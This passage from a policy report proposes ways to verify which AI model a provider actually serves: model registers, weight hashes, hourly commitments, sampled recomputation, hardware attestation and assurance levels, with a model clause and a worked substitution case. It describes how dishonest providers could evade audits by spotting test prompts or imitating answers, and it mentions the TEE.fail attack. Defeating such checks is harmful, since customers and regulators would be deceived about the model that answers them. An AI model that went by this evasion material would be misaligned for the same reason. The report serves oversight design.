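California and Illinois laws create a smaller conflict. Registered auditors in California must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, according to Mondaq, while Illinois lets a developer forbid its auditor to copy or retain material. A firm might therefore be unable to use the same work under both laws. It could keep the hashes, the list of sampled entries, the tolerance and the verdicts, and have the developer store the underlying records. The auditor would then also avoid holding customers' prompts for ten years.

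### Chip makers and cloud companies with a stake in the result

An auditor who relies on attestation has to trust the companies that make and run the hardware instead of the provider. Some of those companies have a financial interest in the audit's result. Google designs AI chips, runs a cloud service and sells its own Gemini models. Google and Amazon have both invested in Anthropic and rent computing power to it, and Microsoft has a similar relationship with OpenAI.

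The Illinois Act prohibits financial interests between the auditor and the developer, but it has no such rule for a supplier whose signature the auditor relies on. An auditor could meet every independence requirement and still base its conclusion on a report signed by one of the developer's shareholders.

Researchers who study verification between rival states worry most about this dependence. Brundage and colleagues, who draw on that work, say that even an AAL-3 audit could not detect a compromised hardware supply chain. At AAL-4, auditors would take apart samples of the hardware, and separate teams would avoid relying on the same suppliers.

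A chip maker seems unlikely to forge reports outright to deceive a domestic regulator. If it were caught signing false reports for one customer, it would lose the trust of all the others, and it would gain little by helping a provider serve a cheaper model. It has a stronger reason to play down flaws in its products, such as the weakness that the TEE.fail attack exploits.

Auditors can reduce their dependence on current suppliers without waiting for new ones. They can require separate reports from the processor and the GPU when different companies make them, and recompute some answers on another manufacturer's chips. Recomputing on different chips requires a wider tolerance, so it is better at detecting a substitute model than at detecting a small change in precision. Auditors should also state in their reports whether a supplier of evidence owns part of the provider or sells competing models.

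### Why providers have not offered attested serving

The leading providers do not appear to sell attested serving for their flagship models, partly for the technical reason that its cost across many servers is still uncertain.

Commercial reasons are probably at least as important. A provider that attests every answer can no longer reroute requests or round its weights without leaving a record that could help a customer sue. It gains little in return, because customers cannot detect these changes and so have little reason to pay for protection against them. Attestation becomes valuable to a provider only when customers start to distrust providers that don't offer it.

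Large customers could change this by requiring receipts in their contracts. A bank that spends tens of millions of dollars a year on one model has more influence than a person with a monthly subscription. But customers have no such influence over a company that sells little to anyone. Brundage and colleagues give the example of Safe Superintelligence, which does not prioritize serving outside customers.

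Insurers have a more direct interest, because an insurer that sets a hospital's premium according to a particular model's safety record needs to know that the hospital is receiving that model. Underwriters Laboratories, which an insurance investigator founded in 1894 to test electrical products, is a precedent. Some insurers are now trying to exclude AI-related harm from their policies, while others sell special cover for it. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on requests for such exclusions, because customers who don't know whether they are covered have less reason to demand audited models. They expect insurance to work better for harm from using AI than for the very uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

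Government purchasing looks like the most practical route to routine audits, because a public buyer can ask for evidence without waiting for a new law. California took a small step in March 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom ordered two departments to recommend new certifications for companies that sell AI to the state. The California Governor's Office's *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026) presents this as a way to raise privacy and security standards. Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) calls the order legally modest. Companies would "attest" to their practices in the ordinary sense of signing a statement, which gives a buyer little more than the provider's word.

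A state hospital system could ask for evidence such as a registered hash and a receipt for each answer. Brundage and colleagues recommend audit requirements in public contracts generally, with the strictest for health and defence. If several large buyers asked for the same evidence, a provider could spread the engineering cost across them. These requirements would not affect developers that do not sell to governments.

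National politics may weaken these incentives. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* reports that President Trump announced a voluntary accord in late September 2026 under which technology leaders would "self-police" AI development. In California, by contrast, an order Newsom signed earlier that month gave officials until 16 November to advise on placing verifiers inside frontier companies to check their safety frameworks.

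### Frequent updates, several clouds and several countries

An annual audit may be out of date within weeks, as the October update to GPT-6 Luna showed. It may also cover only a small part of what a provider runs, which can include previews for partners, versions fine-tuned for particular customers, internal research models and copies of its weights in customers' data centres. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate report on a company's best-known product can mislead readers about the company as a whole.

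One proposal is to check each part of a company as often as it tends to change. An auditor might review management once or twice a year, examine a new model when it launches, and monitor the live service automatically. A certificate would name the model version and safety settings it covered, and would lapse or go under review when either changed. Aviation and information security already have rules of this kind, but AI models change more often, and nobody has agreed how large a change should trigger a new review.

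A hash shows whether a certificate still refers to the weights in service, but someone must still judge whether new weights are less safe. Providers can fairly object that an urgent security fix should not wait for an auditor. A regulator could let them release the fix immediately if they filed the new hash at the same time and accepted a review afterwards.

Serving the same model in several places multiplies the work of auditing it. If a provider offers five models through three clouds in four regions, there are 60 combinations to audit, and checking 299 answers from each takes 17,940 checks. If every model changes every three weeks, the total is about 305,000 checks a year. Solberg estimates that proving one request to a 32-billion-parameter model costs 6.4 cents, which would put the yearly cost at about $20,000. Frontier models would cost more, but the computing would probably remain cheaper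 than the auditors' time. Each cloud may use different chips and software, so auditors would have to measure how much answers can differ without cheating on each one, and repeat some of those measurements after major software updates.

The developer may not have the records an auditor needs. When a cloud company serves the developer's model, the routing logs may belong to the cloud company, which has no audit duty in Illinois for a model it only hosts. The developer would need a contract requiring the cloud company to keep the logs and show them to the auditor.

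National laws can also limit audits that cross borders. Brundage and colleagues note that China requires companies to store personal information and "important data" locally, while US export controls can restrict what foreign nationals may see. An auditor with international staff might not be able to let some of its experts examine the weights.

Much of the evidence can stay in its home country, because a local auditor could recompute answers there and send only the verdict and the registered hash abroad. Regulators would then have to accept each other's auditors. California has taken a step in this direction by telling its agency to let companies reuse suitable parts of earlier audits done under similar rules, and the same approach could extend to foreign audits.

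Auditing foreign providers depends on cooperation between governments. As of January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of no Chinese system that outsiders had tested before release. If a provider and its government both refuse access, a foreign regulator can still test the service through its public interface. Many of the strongest Chinese models have public weights, so the regulator would at least have a reference copy of those models.

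## Writing a verifiability requirement

A law, a licence condition or a purchasing contract can require evidence about a provider's models. The drafter should start with the model register, because every later check compares an answer or a training run with something the provider has filed.

### What the model register must list

A model register lists every version of a model that a provider may serve. A hash of the weights can't identify a version by itself, because Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share the same weights and differ in their filters. Brundage and colleagues use the term "configuration drift" for changes to a model's setup that leave its weights the same. Their examples include enabling a new tool, relaxing a filter's threshold, and changing the routing rules for some users or at certain times of day.

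| Item | What the provider files | Point to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and number format | A hash for each rounded copy in service | Rounding changes the hash, so each copy needs its own |
| Added fine-tuning weights | A hash for each set, and the products that use it | A small added set can remove refusals while the main file stays the same |
| System prompt | A hash of the template, with its blanks named | A prompt that includes today's date would otherwise need a new hash every day |
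| Safety filters | Hashes of the filter models, and their thresholds | The same filter blocks less at a looser threshold |
| Routing rules | The conditions that send a request to another model | The other model needs its own entry |
| Tools and outside data | The tools and databases the model can use | The data may change hourly, so the provider files the source |
| Software and chips | Versions and chip types | These determine the numerical tolerance |

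Each entry needs start and end times, so that an auditor can look up which version should have answered a request at 2 p.m. on 9 August. The entry should also name the safety tests that evaluators ran on that exact version, or state that they tested a different one.

Filing the parts separately keeps the register manageable. Three number formats, four system prompts and two filter settings make 24 combinations, but the provider has to file only nine parts and a list of permitted combinations. The public can see names, dates and hashes, while the auditor also sees the prompts, thresholds and routing rules. The provider should add a random number to anything short enough to guess, such as a threshold, before hashing it.

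### Choosing the claim and the method

A drafter can choose the claim by writing the sentence that the auditor should eventually sign.

| Claim | Sentence for the auditor to sign | Realistic now | Better left for later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | "We are 95% confident that at least 99% of answers came from registered versions" | Recomputing a random sample | A zero-knowledge proof of every answer |
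| Process | "The provider made this model from the filed snapshot and data" | Filing hashes before each run, and trial replays | Proofs of a whole frontier training run |
| Completeness | "We found no undeclared run above the agreed size" | A chip register, hashed job logs and staff interviews | Assurance about small fine-tuning runs |

The identity claim is the best one to start with, because the methods are cheapest and a second auditor can repeat the checks.

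The verification method should depend on how the provider might cheat. Bruckner describes three kinds of dishonest provider: one that substitutes another model but does not inspect its traffic, one that recognises known test prompts and sends them to the real model, and one that imitates the real model's typical answers. Public tests with fixed prompts are reliable only against the first kind. If the drafter suspects anything more elaborate, the rule should require recomputation from committed records.

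People may be more useful than cryptography for checking that a company's logs are complete. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a company's systems, staff and documents. The assessments would be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate problems. An evaluator inside the company might hear about a secret model that isn't in any log, but could not tell a hospital which model wrote a particular summary.

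### The four AI Assurance Levels

The AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed show how much confidence each kind of audit can justify.

| Level | Typical audit | Technical evidence introduced | What it can miss | Readiness, estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months on one system, mostly through an API | Private tests of dangerous capabilities | Undisclosed systems and any intentional concealment | Achievable now |
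| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with partial access to model internals and interviews across the company | Statistical signatures that compare the audited model with the deployed one | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to all models | Proof of training, compute accounting and automatic detection of changes | Compromised chips or monitoring equipment, and collusion between several parties | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
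| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with several independent teams and short-notice inspections | Hardware attestation, tamper-evident logs and destructive testing of sample chips | Entirely new evasion techniques | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They suggest that a company might count as "leading" if, within the past year, it produced a system no more than three months behind the best at the time.

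Their dates for the two highest levels assumed that significant investment would begin soon. Early 2027, now weeks away, looks too soon for AAL-3. The team that proposed zero-knowledge checks of frontier training expected to need about 36 months from June 2026, and the published experiments in replaying language-model training are far below frontier scale.

An AAL describes the whole audit, not any one tool. Hardware attestation enters at AAL-4, but a drafter can ask for it at a lower level for a narrower purpose, such as receipts for hospital customers. Adding those receipts to an AAL-1 audit would not make it an AAL-4 audit. Brundage and colleagues call the levels preliminary sketches that need more rigorous specification, so for now a rule should require the auditor to state and justify a level without making a particular level, such as AAL-2, the legal test.

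### How ready the methods are

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated 20 ways of governing AI models while they are in use. The scale runs from "currently deployable" through "near-term" (roughly two to three years) and "requires R&D" (five to ten years) to "speculative". Fifteen of the 20 came out as currently deployable, which means only that a major provider already runs the underlying technology. They include usage metering, rate limits and output filters, none of which shows which model answered. The methods that would show this rated lower:

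- Attested inference is near-term. Cloud companies already sell suitable enclaves, but none of the four services Ansari studied offers attested answers through its model API. Ansari attributes this to product decisions and not to missing technology.
- Zero-knowledge proofs of inference require R&D.
- Certificates that tie each answer to its prompt, weights and enclave also require R&D.

Ansari then rated each method against different adversaries. None was adequate against a state-level deployer, meaning an operator with a state's resources that runs the model on its own infrastructure. Seventeen were inadequate, and three (attested inference, signed tool calls and rate limits) gave partial protection. Although frontier providers are not states, those with their own data centres have the physical access that the TEE.fail attack requires. A drafter should therefore not rely heavily on attested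 inference's "adequate" rating against a deployer of medium capability.

The ratings are a useful guide but not strong evidence. Ansari assigned them alone, searching vendor documentation from May 2026 by keyword instead of reading it in full. An engineer from outside the field then independently rated seven of the 20 methods, chosen at random. The two agreed on five and differed by one step on the other two, where the engineer was more cautious. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was 0.74 with partial credit for near misses and 0.53 without (1 would be perfect). With only seven methods, one changed rating would move the higher figure by about 0.13.

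The engineer confirmed the ratings for attested inference and zero-knowledge proofs. Nobody rechecked the rating for per-answer certificates or any of the adversary ratings. At least one adversary rating is odd, because attested inference is rated adequate against a medium-capability deployer but not against a low-capability one, which should be easier to stop.

The rating of five to ten years for zero-knowledge proofs also predates FlashProve. It now looks too long for occasional audits, though it may be about right for proving every answer. Per-answer certificates could arrive soon after attested inference, because an enclave that can attest its software can also sign its answers.

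### Sampling rates and custody of the commitments

The rule should require enough sampling to detect a given rate of bad answers at a given confidence level. It should not set a percentage of traffic to sample, because busy and quiet services need about the same number of checks to meet that target. The target should apply separately to each cloud or product.

Someone other than the provider should also hold a copy of its commitments. If the hashes appeared only on its website, the provider could replace them later or show different ones to different visitors. The regulator can easily keep a copy, because a year of hourly root hashes takes up about 280 kilobytes and reveals nothing about customers' prompts. A second copy, held by an independent body, would protect the provider if the regulator's copy were lost or altered.

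The timing of the provider's commitment matters as much as custody. To counter benchmark evasion, *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) proposes that the provider commit to a trace of the model's internal features before it receives the auditor's query. In the experiments, every dishonest strategy either failed a statistical test or forced the provider to run the claimed model at nearly its normal speed, which removes most of the financial reason to cheat.

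The auditor should also file its own plan before it sees any results. Brundage and colleagues recommend this practice, called pre-registration, because it stops an auditor from choosing the success criteria afterwards. Here, the plan would set the tolerance, the sample size and the number of failures that triggers an inquiry.

### Failed checks and honest error

A failed check may result from fraud, a routing fault, a software update that changed the rounding, or a mistake by the auditor. The rule should require the auditor to repeat the check on the same type of chip and software before anyone alleges a violation. If the answer still fails, the auditor can compare it with other register entries, since a match would identify the model used instead.

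A provider that serves the wrong model by mistake should still correct the fault, tell the affected customers and refund any difference in price. Fines should depend on conduct. A provider that finds a fault and reports it promptly should normally pay no fine, while one that files a false entry or destroys records should pay far more than it could have saved by cheating. If reporting a fault led to the same fine as concealing it, engineers would have a reason not to look for faults. Ansari recommends following the aviation safety practice of separating incident reports from liability.

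Providers also need a fair process. Brundage and colleagues propose letting them correct factual errors in a draft and recording their objections in the final audit file. Disputes would go to arbitration without holding up the rest of the audit. For an identity check, an arbitrator could have a second auditor recompute the disputed answers.

### A model clause

The first paragraph extends an idea from Guo and colleagues, whose scheme has the provider commit to a reference model when it deploys the service.

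1. Before serving a model, the provider shall file a register entry that identifies its weights, number format, added weights, system prompt, filters, routing rules, tools and software.
2. The provider shall answer requests only with a version that the register shows as in force at that time.
3. The provider shall record each answer, give the customer a hash of the record, and send the regulator a root hash of all records every hour. It shall keep each record for 60 days, or for one hour if the customer's contract restricts storage.
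4. An independent auditor shall choose records at random after the regulator has received the root hash, and shall check them by a method that the regulator has approved.
5. A chosen record that the provider cannot produce counts as a failed check.
6. The provider shall correct any departure from paragraph 2 and notify affected customers. It shall pay no fine if the departure was unintentional and it reported the departure before the auditor chose an affected record.
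7. The regulator shall review the approved methods and the numerical tolerance every year.

Where contracts restrict storage, the auditor would have to draw and check the sample within the hour, so most of that work would need to be automated. The drafter would also have to add definitions, penalties and an appeal route.

### A worked example

Suppose a provider called Larkfield sells a model called Lark. Lark handles 1.8 million requests a day through Larkfield's own API and 200,000 through a cloud company. Larkfield also sells Lark Economy, the same model with its weights rounded to 4 bits. Both products have register entries.

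In the first year, the requirement covers only the identity claim. The auditor starts by recomputing 50,000 answers known to be genuine. Ten of them, or 1 in 5,000, fail even when repeated on matching hardware. The auditor then tests answers from Lark Economy against Lark's entry and catches 90% of them. At that detection rate, if 1% of a channel's answers come from Lark Economy, the auditor needs 332 checks per channel every four weeks for a 95% chance of catching at least one. That is 83 checks a week per channel, or 8,632 a year across both channels.

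One failure leads to questions. Two failures in the same channel and the same four-week period trigger a formal inquiry. Chance alone would trigger an inquiry about once in 18 years. If 1% of answers came from the Economy copy, an inquiry would open in about 80% of periods.

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before launch | Larkfield files its entries, and the auditor confirms that the hash matches the model that safety evaluators tested |
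| Every hour | Larkfield sends the regulator a root hash |
| Every week | The auditor recomputes 83 answers per channel and tests the public service from ordinary accounts |
| At every change | Larkfield files a new entry, which for an urgent security fix can take effect immediately |
| Every quarter | The auditor publishes the number of checks, failures and open inquiries |
| Every year | A second auditor repeats some checks, and the regulator reviews the tolerance |

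In week 22, two of the 83 answers from the cloud channel fail, and both fail again on matching hardware.

1. On day 1, the auditor opens an inquiry, and Larkfield must preserve all its records for the cloud service.
2. On day 2, the auditor finds that both answers match Lark Economy. They came from the same region on the same two days, when that region handled 120,000 requests.
3. By day 5, the auditor has checked another 200 answers from those two days, of which 61 fail. None of 200 answers from the region's other days does.
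4. On day 8, Larkfield explains that its engineers moved Economy servers into the region during an overload and forgot to change the routing table. The deployment logs support this.
5. On day 15, the auditor sends Larkfield a draft finding. Larkfield shows that the fault ended three hours earlier than the draft stated, and the auditor corrects the time.
6. On day 30, the auditor issues the final finding: an unintentional breach of paragraph 2.

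In the extra sample, 30.5% of answers failed the check. Allowing for the 10% of Economy answers that pass it, about 34% of the region's answers over the two days came from the wrong model, or about 41,000 answers (plausible range 32,000 to 49,000). The routing logs can then show which answers these were, so a hospital that bought Lark through the cloud could find out which of its summaries to review.

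Larkfield does not qualify for the exemption in paragraph 6 because the auditor found the fault first. The regulator imposes a small fine and orders refunds, notices to customers and double sampling in the cloud channel for 12 weeks. It also looks up the safety tests for Lark Economy. If there had been none, the public would have been using an untested model for two days, which would have been a much more serious finding. If the records for those days had been missing, every answer drawn from them would have counted as a failure, and the regulator would have had reason to suspect concealment.

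Larkfield takes on three more duties in the third year. It must issue attested receipts to health and government customers, while the auditor still recomputes some of the answers those customers receive in case someone has stolen a chip's signing key. It must file hashes of the starting model, data and settings before each major fine-tuning run, and let the auditor replay sampled steps where a pilot has shown that this works. It must also submit a register of its chips and quarterly accounts of their use. Larkfield may offer zero-knowledge proofs instead of recomputation.

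The regulator also wants to detect substitution in 0.1% of answers. This takes 3,328 checks per channel every four weeks, or about 86,500 a year across all channels, so the auditor has to automate them. The threshold for an inquiry must also change, because at the old threshold of two failures, honest errors alone would trigger almost four inquiries a year. Raising the threshold to four would reduce these to about one every eight years, but a provider that substituted the Economy copy for 0.1% of answers would then trigger an inquiry in only half of the four-week periods. The regulator would have to accept slower detection or reduce the rate of honest failures, for example by narrowing the range of permitted chips and software.

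Recomputation would not reliably catch an 8-bit copy at either stage, because the copy's answers are much closer to the original's. Attested receipts would help for the customers who receive them.

### A technical mandate or an outcome-based duty

Larkfield's regulator could write the method into the law, requiring 332 recomputed answers per channel. It could instead specify an outcome, requiring that at least 99% of answers come from registered versions and leaving the provider to show that they do.

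An outcome-based duty holds up better as technology changes. A law written in 2024 might have ruled out zero-knowledge proofs as too slow, but they now work for sampled answers. Brundage and colleagues favour general goals with flexible practices because companies learn to optimise for fixed metrics and standards traditionally take years to update, while AI changes within months. The FRONTIER bill, proposed in the U.S. House of Representatives, takes an outcome-style approach by defining "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation".

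In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl criticizes one version of this approach, in which the government sets the outcomes and licenses private verifiers, and developers that opt in get some protection from lawsuits. Scholl compares the verifiers to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crash. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans and could go to a more compliant agency if they disliked the rating. The penalties came about a decade later and never threatened the agencies' survival. Scholl also notes that the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX were fined only $745,000.

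This is a serious objection to outcome-based duties about catastrophic risk, where nobody may know for years whether a verifier was too lenient. It is weaker for identity claims, because a second auditor can recompute the same answers within days. A lenient auditor therefore runs a real risk of being caught. The regulator should still choose the auditor, or at least repeat some of the checks.

The law should specify the few technical duties that cannot be met retroactively, and set outcomes for the rest. If a provider does not keep records at the time, no later method can recover them. The law should therefore include the register, the hourly commitments, the storage period and the auditor's right to choose the sample. The sample size, tolerance and list of approved methods can go into guidance that the regulator updates every year. The model clause follows this division.

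### Waiting or piloting now

Ziosi and colleagues say policymakers face an evidence dilemma: acting too early may entrench ineffective rules, while waiting leaves society exposed to serious risks. There are good reasons to wait. Auditors have no agreed numerical tolerance, the costs of attested serving across many machines are uncertain, and official advice is still developing. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), an expert group in California was due to report in November on whether the state should set standards for an adequate AI audit. The UK's AI Security Institute also prefers to start with voluntary practice. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) explains that it wants to help develop methods that could later inform formal standards, rather than mandate requirements.

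But waiting will not produce some of the missing evidence, because only tests on real services can show how often honest answers fail verification or how much staff time an inquiry takes. Brundage and colleagues want the leading companies to start AAL-3 pilots now, using intensive vetting of auditors where the technology is not ready, and to publish what works and what doesn't. They also note that there has been little research on whether outsiders can detect changes to system prompts, filters or serving software.

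Fist, Khan and colleagues propose criteria in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that help decide which parts of the requirement should come first. One is that a policy should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks never materialise. Another is that it should not create a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused. Their seven priority areas include faster development of verification technology.

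A register and hourly hashes easily meet the cost test, and they would help find ordinary faults like the ones that affected Claude in 2025. Recomputing a few thousand answers a year probably meets it too. Moving a provider's whole service into enclaves and replaying every fine-tuning run do not yet meet it. A regulator could therefore require the first-year duties now and pilot the third-year ones with a single product.

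The pilot should include planted failures. With the agreement of a few senior managers, the regulator could have a substitute model answer a small share of test traffic, without telling the auditor or the engineers who handle the auditor's requests. If the auditor missed more of these substitutions than the design predicted, the regulator would have to improve the method before making it compulsory. The law could bring the third-year duties into force only if results like these met published targets for detection, false alarms and cost, rather than automatically after two years.
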